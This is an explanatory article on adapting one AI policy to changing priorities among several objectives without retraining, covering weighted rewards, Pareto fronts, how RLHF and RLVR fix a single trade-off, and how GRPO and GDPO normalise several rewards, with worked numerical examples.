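# Adapting one AI policy to changing priorities among several objectives without retraining

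## The problem of changing priorities among several objectives

Most useful AI systems serve people who want several things at once and whose priorities change. A company may want a report to be finished quickly, to be good and to satisfy a regulator, and the order of these priorities may change while the report is being written. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores, has a subfield for problems with several objectives. One of its aims is to train a single system that can adapt to new priorities without retraining.

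*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) presents Manager Agent Gym, a simulator in which an AI manager splits a project into tasks, assigns them to human and AI workers, and checks on their progress. In the simulator's standard pattern of preference shifts, the client of a 100-step project cares mainly about speed at first, then puts quality first from step 35 and compliance with the rules first from step 70. In shorter projects, the changes come proportionally earlier. The manager may have only a partial view of the client's priorities, so it can still be prioritizing speed when it reaches step 35.

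### Rewards, weights and the Pareto front

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action in a given situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer. The policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how likely each answer is.

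The thermostat has one objective. Suppose the householder also minds the gas bill. Each action now earns two scores, one for comfort and one for cost, and the list of them is a reward vector. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the general problem in the same way. It is the ordinary one, with states, actions and probabilities of moving between states, except that the reward is a list with one entry per objective. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these lists over time,

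V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. V is itself a list, and that is where the trouble starts. Two single numbers always have an order, but one policy can beat another on comfort and lose to it on cost.

A weight vector settles such cases. *C-MORL* (2024), a paper on training policies for many trade-offs at once, uses the standard definition: one weight per objective, none negative, all summing to one. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives a single number, the weighted sum:

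total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Scalarization means turning a reward vector into one number, whatever the formula. The stakeholder is the person or body whose priorities the weights describe. A preference shift is a change in those weights after training.

Some outcomes can be compared without assigning weights to the objectives. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and no sensible stakeholder would choose the dominated outcome. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates form the Pareto front, along which improving one objective always worsens another. Hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of solutions dominates, measures how much of the front the set covers.

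### Three plans under three sets of weights

The project can serve as a numerical example, using illustrative numbers. The manager can choose between rushing the work under Plan A, taking more care under Plan B, and putting everything through review under Plan C. Each plan's scores stay the same from step to step. The weights on speed, quality and compliance are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) early in the project, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in the middle and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) late.

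| Plan | Speed | Quality | Compliance | Early total | Middle total | Late total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.69** | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.665 | **0.73** | 0.615 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.70 | **0.80** |

Plan A's early total, for instance, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.69. Plan A is best at first, then B, then C. All three lie on the Pareto front, since each scores highest on one objective. A plan scoring (0.5, 0.8, 0.4) would not be on it, because B scores higher on every objective.

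A policy's regret is the difference between its score and the best score available under the current weights. A manager that stays with A has no regret in the early phase, 0.25 per step in the middle phase and 0.41 per step at the end. The early margin is small enough that moving 0.05 of the weight from speed to quality puts B ahead of A, by 0.6775 to 0.665. A system that has to guess the weights can therefore pick the wrong plan after a small error, although the regret is also small when the scores are that close.

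A weighted sum can miss plans that belong on the front. Consider a plan scoring (0.5, 0.55, 0.55). None of A, B and C dominates it, but no set of weights will select it. A coin toss between A and C averages (0.55, 0.6, 0.6), which is better on all three objectives, so under any weights at least one of A and C must score higher than the plan. If the policy may toss that coin, the plan is no longer on the front, and missing it does not matter. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the general result that if the range of achievable values is convex, meaning that it contains all such averages, every point on the front can be reached with some weighted sum. Random choice is not always acceptable, though, and Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to it when the choice is between medicines.

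Real projects have longer lists of objectives. Each workflow in the Manager Agent Gym simulator has five to seven preferences. In the legal workflows, governance gets 35% of the weight, compliance 25%, quality 20%, and speed and cost 10% each. To measure what Masters and colleagues call preference alignment, the simulator puts the scores on a common scale and then computes their weighted sum, as in the table.

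Compliance is slightly awkward to include in such a sum. Plan A wins the early phase with a compliance score of 0.3, which is tolerable if the score measures how tidy the paperwork is, but not if it reflects broken laws. The position paper *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* separates objectives that a system may trade off from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. Manager Agent Gym similarly deducts points for breaching a soft constraint, but sets the constraint score to zero and ends the project if a hard one is breached. In the running example, compliance means only the part that the client is willing to trade off.

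### How language models come to have one reward

Two training methods supply most of the reward signal for current language models, and both usually deliver a single number.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer one score, to match those picks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the usual formula in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training then pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as, because it may otherwise exploit mistakes in the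 reward model. An annotator who prefers a short answer to a slightly more accurate one has made a trade-off between two objectives. That trade-off influences r but can't be identified from the score alone.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can compare the answer with a known solution. The model receives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. RLHF is still used alongside RLVR. According to Lambert, the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 mixed verifiable rewards with reward models of general preferences. In the running example, a clock could check speed, but quality would mostly need human judgement or a model of it.

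Masters and colleagues object that both RLHF and RLVR assume a fixed reward. Some later methods let the preferences behind the reward drift over time, but they still optimise one objective. A manager trained on the early totals would learn to choose A, and its reward would not separately record the quality and compliance it gave up. Hayes and colleagues had concluded in 2021 that when preferences change, someone has to retrain or update a single-objective agent.

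Unlike most older agents, a language model can be given new priorities through its prompt. The client can write that compliance now comes first. Testing is needed to determine whether the model then shifts by the right amount and keeps to the new balance for 30 steps.

### What "without retraining" allows

Retraining means updating the main policy's parameters after the priorities have changed. Even a brief fine-tuning run counts. Any method that leaves those parameters unchanged is allowed. The operator may give the policy a new weight vector, reword its instructions, or have it produce several answers and keep the one with the highest total under the new weights. The operator may also fit a small user-specific vector, such as the three weights themselves, to one person's feedback. Techniques that change a model's output while it runs, without changing its main parameters, are called test-time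 alignment.

"Without retraining" applies only after deployment, so a system can meet the condition even if it needed long and expensive preparation. For example, Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2025), in *ARCANE*, trained a manager on 175 tasks to turn a stakeholder's wishes into a rubric, a list of weighted, checkable criteria. After training, the manager passed the rubric to a worker model as text, and the worker's parameters did not change. A stakeholder can edit the criteria or the weights directly.

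A collection of policies can also adapt to changing priorities without retraining. Hayes and colleagues describe systems that learn several policies in advance and switch between them when the user's preferences change. However, the operator must train and store many policies, whereas a weight-conditioned policy, which takes the objectives' weights as an input, is a single network.

There are two practical reasons to avoid retraining. First, priorities can change faster than a model can be trained. Lambert reports that the final run for one openly documented reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. Adapting a model to new objective weights could take far less time, but even a day is too long for a client who wants a different balance at the next step. Second, many organisations rent their models through an interface that doesn't let them change the parameters,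 and *ARCANE* describes this as the realistic case for a manager in charge of outside workers.

### New weights, new objectives and new stakeholders

People describe several different events as a change of priorities, and a system that copes with one may fail at another.

In the running example, only the weights on known objectives change. The scores of plans A, B and C stay the same, so whatever the manager has learned about how its actions affect speed, quality and compliance remains true. Hayes and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the environment, where the same actions begin to have different effects. Manager Agent Gym contains both kinds of change. In its contract-negotiation workflow, a lawyer joins at about step 25 and a paralegal leaves at about step 60. If the paralegal's departure slows the work, plan A's speed score falls even though the client's priorities have not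 changed. A system that mistook the slowdown for the client caring less about speed would respond wrongly.

Adding a new objective is harder than reweighting existing ones. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city, with pollution as one of its objectives. A map of the results shows relatively high pollution around a school. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the reward vector has only one entry for pollution across the whole area. The designers have to split that entry in two, with a separate score for sensitive places, and the policy may never have learned which actions do well on the new score. Plain-language rubrics make this easier, since a stakeholder can add a criterion by writing a sentence, but something must still check that criterion and the policy must already be able to satisfy it.

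A new stakeholder may bring new weights, new objectives or both. The same guide gives the example of military purchasing. A submarine can take more than ten years to build, and the government that ordered it may lose office long before delivery. Its successor inherits the programme with different priorities, so what a system inferred from the old government's feedback is no longer reliable. A second stakeholder may also join the first instead of replacing it. Hayes and colleagues stress the difference between objectives and agents. Adding a compliance officer to the project is not the same as raising the weight on compliance, because the officer may also care about speed and the client is still involved.

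### The research question

In October 2025, Masters and colleagues asked how a manager agent can learn a robust policy able to "efficiently adapt to non-stationary stakeholder preferences over multiple objectives" without costly retraining. "Non-stationary" means that the preferences change over time. The question accompanied the release of Manager Agent Gym, where managers built on GPT-5 struggled to meet goals, constraints and deadlines together.

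They are right that existing multi-objective methods fix the objectives in advance, which is why a new objective causes so much trouble. But their claim that these methods break when the weights shift during use is too strong. With a set of ready-made policies of the kind that Hayes and colleagues describe, an operator who knows the new weights can switch to a suitable policy without further training. Preparing for changed preferences was one of the main arguments those researchers made for multi-objective methods. The methods do not explain how the system can find out that the weights have changed, and what the new ones are, when the stakeholder offers only a complaint or an edited draft.

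Masters and colleagues suggested two approaches. The first is to infer a new weight vector from a few corrections, meaning any small pieces of feedback that carry information about the weights. For example, if the client twice sends back a hasty draft after step 35 and asks for a slower, more careful one, the system would move its estimate from the early weights towards the middle ones and switch from A to B. The second is to have a manager talk to the stakeholder and reweight the objectives, then give each worker a task with a single score to maximise, so that the workers don't need to understand the trade-off.

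When they wrote, no one had explored either route in settings that combine verifiable rewards with several agents. *ARCANE* took up the second route two months later, but its manager questions the stakeholder only once, before any work begins, and the paper leaves revising the rubric during the work to future research. This limit matters for the 100-step project.

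## Deciding whether one fixed reward is enough

A designer who knows the client's weights, and knows that they will never change, does not need an adaptive policy. With fixed weights, the weighted sum of the objectives is a single reward, and a policy that maximises it serves that client as well as possible. In the first 35 steps of the example project, no manager could beat one trained on the early weights.

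At step 35 the client wants a different trade-off, but the manager can't switch to it. Its parameters reflect the old objective weights, which an operator can't isolate and change. Both of the usual training methods for language models have this limitation.

### How RLHF settles on one trade-off

In RLHF, nobody has to write down the trade-off between objectives. Suppose developers show 100 annotators two drafts of a report, one quick and rough, the other slow and careful, and 70 pick the careful one. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability of picking one draft over the other to σ of the difference in their scores, where σ is the logistic function. A 70% probability corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), so the reward model learns to score the careful draft about 0.85 higher. In practice, annotators compare many different pairs, and developers fit the reward model to all of them at once.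 *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the average of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the annotator chose and y₂ is the other one.

Developers then train the policy to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). If the original model was equally likely to write either draft and β is 0.2, the trained model is about 70 times as likely to write the careful one. A 70–30 split among annotators has become roughly a 99–1 split in the output, and the 30 people who wanted a quick draft hardly ever get one.

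Choosing a different algorithm doesn't help much. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the main policy-gradient methods, from REINFORCE through PPO to GRPO, back to the same aim of maximising the expected value of one number per sampled answer. Direct preference optimization is not in this family because it trains the policy directly on annotators' comparisons of answers, but those comparisons already contain the annotators' trade-off between objectives.

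### What pooling hides when annotators differ

The 70% figure could come from 100 similar people who all lean slightly towards care, or from two groups with firm, opposing views. The fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases.

Pooling annotators' comparisons can even give the wrong plan the highest score. Suppose 55% of annotators hold the early weights from the example and 45% hold the late ones, and each reliably picks the plan with the higher total. The first group ranks the plans A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. Plan A then wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 45%, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair scores A highest. But averaged over all annotators, A's total is 0.555 and B's is 0.6425. The reward model misses this because each comparison records which plan won but not by how much, and the first group prefers A to B by only 0.025, while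 the second prefers B to A by 0.225.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call unrecorded differences of this kind hidden context. They proved that it makes ordinary preference learning rank answers by Borda count, which is in effect how often each answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. The problem is milder if annotators are inconsistent on close calls, because the inconsistency gives some indication of how close the answers are. Better statistics alone won't settle how to combine several stakeholders' wishes fairly.

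### How RLVR fixes one through checks and coefficients

The reward in RLVR reflects people's priorities, even though a program computes it. People choose what the program checks, and any objective without a check has a weight of zero. If there are several checks, people also choose how to add up the scores.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training agents that search for information before answering, uses a typical formula in which the reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for retrieval progress. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so the bonus can never lift a completely wrong answer above a completely right one. The coefficient can affect how partly correct answers rank. An answer that scores 0.6 with full retrieval progress gets 0.85 and ranks above an answer that scores 0.8 with none. The researchers compared several coefficients on saved runs before training with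 this reward, using 3,840 runs in the main sample.

However carefully they chose it, 0.25 is one trade-off. An operator who later wants more thorough retrieval can edit the formula in a second, but the trained policy still behaves as 0.25 taught it to. (Adding the scores together also blurs the training signal from each of them, which is a separate problem.)

### The loss over 100 steps

How much this matters depends on how good the fixed trade-off is. In the example project, multiplying each plan's totals by the lengths of the three phases (35, 35 and 30 steps) gives the following scores.

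| Plans used | First 35 steps | Next 35 steps | Last 30 steps | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C (perfect adaptation) | 24.15 | 25.55 | 24.00 | **73.7** | – |
| Always B | 23.28 | 25.55 | 18.45 | **67.3** | 8.7% |
| Always C | 15.75 | 24.50 | 24.00 | **64.3** | 12.8% |
| Always A | 24.15 | 16.80 | 11.70 | **52.7** | 28.6% |

A designer who knew the schedule in advance could find the best fixed plan without trying all three. Because the totals are linear in the weights, the best fixed plan is the one that scores highest under the average weights, here (0.31, 0.405, 0.285). That is plan B, which loses less than 9%. A designer who trained on the client's opening weights would get plan A and lose more than a quarter.

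Adaptation is therefore worthwhile only if it is done well, because its advantage over a good compromise is small enough that an imperfect system can erase it. If a network can follow any weights but carries out every plan 10% less well than a specialist, it totals 66.3. A manager that carries out the plans perfectly but reacts to each change 15 steps late totals 67.2. Both do worse than always choosing B.

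The example favors the fixed policy because B does reasonably well on every objective. Without B, the best fixed policy is C, which does nearly 12% worse than a manager that switches from A to C at step 35.

### What a weighted sum cannot pick

So far the client's wishes have taken the form of weights, but weights can't express every preference. Suppose there are two objectives and three possible outcomes, with scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the weights are w and 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the third outcome loses under every set of weights. But a client who judges an outcome by its worse score would choose it, since the worse scores are 0, 0 and 0.4. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (*Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021) describe such outcomes as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front.

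Tossing a coin to choose between the first two outcomes fixes the average here, as it did with plans A and C, giving (0.5, 0.5). This may solve the problem for a client with a thousand small jobs, but not for a client with one project, which will end at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its worse score will be 0.

A single reward can still rank (0.4, 0.4) highest. Instead of a weighted sum, the designer can use the smaller of the two scores, calculated once the result is finished. This works when a reward covers a whole outcome, as it often does for a language model's answer. It is harder when rewards arrive step by step.

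Weights are also easy to misread as proportions. He et al. trained policies for a simulated fisherman who can either fish or gather wood, with nine weights on wood from 0.1 to 0.9. The resulting policies did not follow the weights, and one objective dominated. But if an hour of fishing is as likely to yield a fish as an hour of gathering is to yield a log, a weight of 0.6 on wood makes gathering the better choice every hour, so the optimal policy never fishes. That would not be a fault in the training, because a weight of 0.6 does not express a wish for 60% wood.

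A client may want the best possible main score as long as a second score averages at least zero, and a fixed weight on the second score can fail to enforce that limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the reinforcement-learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári, gives a small example. An agent that starts on the left can stay there for no reward, or move right, which adds 1 to the main score and subtracts 1 from the second. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both. If three-quarters of starts are on the left, always moving breaks the limit, and always staying earns a main score of only 0.25. Moving a third of the time earns 0.5 and meets the limit exactly. The correct weight on the second score is 1, which makes moving worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. Training on the combined reward could therefore produce a policy that always moves, always stays,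 or mixes the two in any proportion.

Szepesvári adds that if such a mixture randomly decides what each visitor to a website sees, the site's owners will struggle to explain or reproduce any particular decision. Agnihotri's method for language models, in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), maximises one objective while holding the others above adjustable thresholds.

### The dispute over scalar reward

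Researchers disagree about whether a single reward is enough even in principle. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to mislead thieves. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, received a reward only at the end of each game of Go, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and from that it learned new openings and how to balance attack and defence. Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar (a single number) and hold that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

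Vamplew and colleagues agreed that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation, but rejected Silver and colleagues' claims about the rest. They pointed out that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so the scalar problem is a special case of the vector problem. They also noted that the brain values food more during hunger and drink more during thirst, so if it has a common currency for rewards, the exchange rates keep changing. Selection for reproduction alone produced animals with many internal rewards, which might seem to support Silver and colleagues. Vamplew and colleagues accepted that an artificial agent might develop such rewards too, but thought designing them in was more practical.

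Part of their case concerns safety. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory, where the control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that the right trade-off is unknown and hand the decision to a person, or shut down if nobody is available. Afterwards it could also report which trade-off it had made, giving an investigator much more information than a single total would.

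Their argument about adaptation is the most relevant to changing priorities. An agent with a vector reward can follow its current priorities and learn about others from the same experience. It can work out that plan A is worth 0.39 to the late client if it recorded A's scores as (0.9, 0.4, 0.3), but not if it recorded only the early total of 0.69. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about where intelligence comes from, and it doesn't imply that an agent trained on one total can switch to another. Even if the hypothesis is right, a designer would do well to keep the scores separate.

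### What the theorems prove

The formal results concern Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always find a Markov reward that captures a given task. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. One of their examples amounts to a guard who passes two doors and must lock exactly one, no matter which. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, locking and not locking must be equally good at each door, but then locking both doors or neither scores just as well.

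They also gave an efficient linear programming method that either finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. These results assume a fixed task, so they don't address shifting weights. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) extends the analysis by proving that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some vector of Markov rewards.

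Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth, which is that adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it. The guard's task breaks the fifth axiom because locking the first door reverses the preference about the second. Expanding the state to record what happened at the first door removes the problem. A language model's state already includes everything it has written. Threshold constraints can break independence, the standard axiom that mixing the same third prospect into two others must not change which is better. A taxi company that balances safety, punctuality and energy use can manage with one reward if its trade-offs satisfy all five axioms.

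*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves the result closest to this problem: a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several expected scores only if the ranking uses a linear weighting of those scores. Except in degenerate cases, then, no Markov reward is equivalent to ranking by the worst score, or to a strict order of priority in which the second objective only breaks ties on the first. For example, an agent might add one point to either of two totals at each step, with the goal of keeping the lower total as high as possible. It has to know which total is lower, but a Markov reward does not depend on that history.

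The theorem is about reproducing the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate note that any single deterministic policy that ignores history is optimal under some Markov reward. They also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training in complex environments seldom finds the best one.

This limits the form that preferences can take and has little to do with whether they change. When the client changes the weights from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), both sets of priorities are linear, and a Markov reward can express either. But if the client announces at step 70 that nothing else counts until compliance reaches 0.8, no new set of weights can express that instruction exactly.

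One reward can even cover changing priorities, provided that the state includes the current weights. It does in the formal model of Masters and colleagues, where the weights can change over time and the reward at each step is the weighted sum using that step's weights. The manager may still be unable to see the weights, and it will have learned to respond to them only if they varied during training. For linear weights, these are the problems with optimising a single objective, rather than the "expressivity gap" that Masters and colleagues describe.

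### Choosing between a fixed, stored or adaptive policy

A designer can decide whether one fixed reward is enough by doing a rough version of the 100-step calculation. This requires the weight vectors the client might plausibly hold, how long each is likely to last, and an estimate of how the available policies score on each objective. If the client cares about a worst score or a threshold, the designer should change the formula first, because better weights won't help.

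A fixed compromise is the right choice when one policy comes close to the best score under every plausible weight vector, or when priorities change so often that an adaptive system would spend most of each phase finding out about the last change. In the example, the manager should stay with B if adapting would lose more than 6.4 points through clumsier work, late reactions and time spent questioning the client.

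Stored policies suit a client whose priorities fall into a few recognisable states. A manager that holds only B and C, and switches once at step 70, scores 72.8, within 1.2% of perfect adaptation. The operator can also test each policy before anyone relies on it. With weights in steps of 0.1, three objectives allow 66 weight vectors and seven allow 8,008, and He and colleagues consider it impractical to train a separate language model for every preference. But the number of policies worth keeping can be far smaller, as in the example, where the 66 vectors lead to only three different plans.

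A fully adaptive policy makes sense when the best behaviour changes so gradually with the weights that a short list of policies can't cover it, or when nobody can predict which weights the client will choose. It also needs new weights to arrive quickly and reliably. They do if the client announces each change, but if the client only sends back drafts, the manager has to infer the weights, and a delay of 15 steps is enough to make plan B the better choice.

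## Keeping the rewards separate and comparable

Stored and adaptive policies both need a reward vector that an operator can reweight later. Recording three numbers instead of one is easy, but the numbers must also be comparable, because a weight of 0.6 on speed has no definite meaning until someone defines a unit of speed.

### Building the reward vector

Designers should choose objectives that the client might later want to weigh differently, and give each its own scorer. If a reviewer lowers a report's "overall quality" score because it was late, that score already includes a tradeoff between quality and speed, and changing the weights later can't remove it.

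The designer should also check whether two scores measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the reward vector contains speed, a reviewer's mark for quality, and an accuracy score that almost always agrees with that mark. Giving each a weight of one-third then gives quality two-thirds of the influence. The designer can merge the two scores or split one weight between them. Correlated scores are not always redundant, though, since distinct objectives may rise together in the early data and diverge later.

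The scores then need a common scale. Suppose plans A, B and C keep their scores for speed and compliance, but reviewers mark quality out of 10 instead of 1. With equal weights, one extra mark for quality counts as much as moving speed from its worst value to its best. Under the early weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which should favour A, plan A scores 1.77, B 2.96 and C 2.61. The client asked for speed first, but the manager picks B because quality now has 81% of the effective weight.

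A simple remedy is to choose two anchors for each objective, such as 0 for the worst tolerable result and 1 for the best realistic one, and keep them fixed. An objective's weight then always represents the value of moving from its lower anchor to its upper one.

### GRPO and the reward with the widest spread

A common scale does not guarantee that training will respect the weights. Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. Each answer gets a total reward, and its advantage is

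advantage = (its total − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Comparing answers with each other removes the need for a critic, a second network that the older method PPO uses to estimate expected reward.

With several objectives, the rewards are usually added up and the total normalised to give the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the advantage then mostly follows whichever reward varies most. If the rewards are independent, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy therefore learns almost entirely from the second reward, even though the two are weighted equally.

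Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readability. When GPT-4o-mini compared translations, this model beat its untrained version only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers instead normalised each reward separately before adding them, the trained model won 68.8% of the time.

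### The collapse, and how GDPO avoids it

GRPO can also lose information when the rewards have the same scale. For example, a group might have two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks of equal weight. If the first answer passes neither check and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second answer passes both checks, the totals are 0 and 2. Their mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the advantages are again −1 and +1, and the second answer gets no more credit for passing two checks than for passing one.

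Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) described this collapse in *GDPO* and addressed it by normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, as Ichihara and colleagues had done. When the answers differ on one check, the sums are −1 and +1. When they differ on both, the sums are −2 and +2. (The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which keeps their size stable as designers add rewards and preserves the two-to-one ratio.

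GRPO still distinguishes between different totals within a group. If the totals are 0, 1 and 2, the answer with 2 gets a higher advantage than the answer with 1. GDPO, meanwhile, does not break every tie. If each of three answers passes exactly one of two checks, all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues offer this as a case where GDPO does better.

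They compared the methods on tool calling, mathematics and programming. In tool calling, the model had to choose the right software function, fill in its arguments and follow an output format. The mathematics runs had rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The programming runs shown here also had a reward for code that runs without errors.

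| Task | Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Other objective, GRPO | Other objective, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% |
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% |
| AIME mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
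| AIME mathematics | Qwen3 4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% |
| CodeContests programming | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% too long | 15.8% |

GDPO compared best with GRPO on AIME, a competition for strong school students. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier mathematics benchmarks. Both methods made answers shorter but lost some accuracy on AIME. Before this training, the 7B model scored 55.4% on AIME, and 85.6% of its answers were too long.

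Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates the totals of 1 and 2, but the 1.5B tool-calling model trained this way never produced the correct format.

Later comparisons were less favourable to GDPO. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B mathematics model with two rewards, one from checking the final answer and one from a process reward model, which rates individual reasoning steps. GDPO averaged 37.6% across seven benchmarks, and GRPO on the unweighted sum of the rewards averaged 37.5%. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) treated each test of a short program as a separate reward. A 0.6B model trained with GDPO solved 36.5% of the problems completely, against 42.5% when trained with GRPO on the share of tests passed. With a 4B model, both methods reached 66.6%. Separate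 normalisation is therefore reasonable to try, but it does not reliably improve results.

### What normalising does to the weights

GDPO also changes the trade-off set by the weights. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that it in effect divides each weight by that reward's spread among the answers to the same prompt. If the answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.02 in speed and 0.2 in quality, then under equal weights a given gain in speed counts ten times as much as the same gain in quality. On the next prompt, the ratio may be reversed. Pass-or-fail rewards mostly avoid this problem because their standard deviation in groups of four is always 0.50 or 0.58, unless all four pass or all four fail.

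Dividing by a small spread can also magnify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that reward models' scores may differ slightly for no good reason, and concludes that normalisation helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and tightly clustered. For these reasons, designers should keep the fixed-scale scores as the permanent record and use normalised scores only for training.

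Some imbalance remains even after GDPO's correction, because a reward contributes nothing in a group where every answer gets the same score. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures a reward's contribution by the sum of its squared advantages and shows that, under idealised conditions, this sum is proportional to the share of groups in which the reward varies. If quality varies in 80% of groups and compliance in 20%, quality contributes four times as much. The paper's correction divides each reward's weight by the square root of that share, which here doubles compliance's weight relative to quality's and makes their contributions equal.

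Correcting for correlation is riskier. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the overlap between rewards before adding them. With three tool-calling rewards, the training reward was 3.8% higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on new problems did not improve. The correction can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted a and b, the smaller weight becomes negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. In a mathematics run where correctness and format were almost identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The researchers also note that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw scores.

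A weight may have little effect when one objective is much easier than another. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and its share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length then relaxed the length limit steadily. However, the conditional length score depends partly on correctness, so a designer who wants to reweight later should store the plain length score and apply the condition in the training formula.

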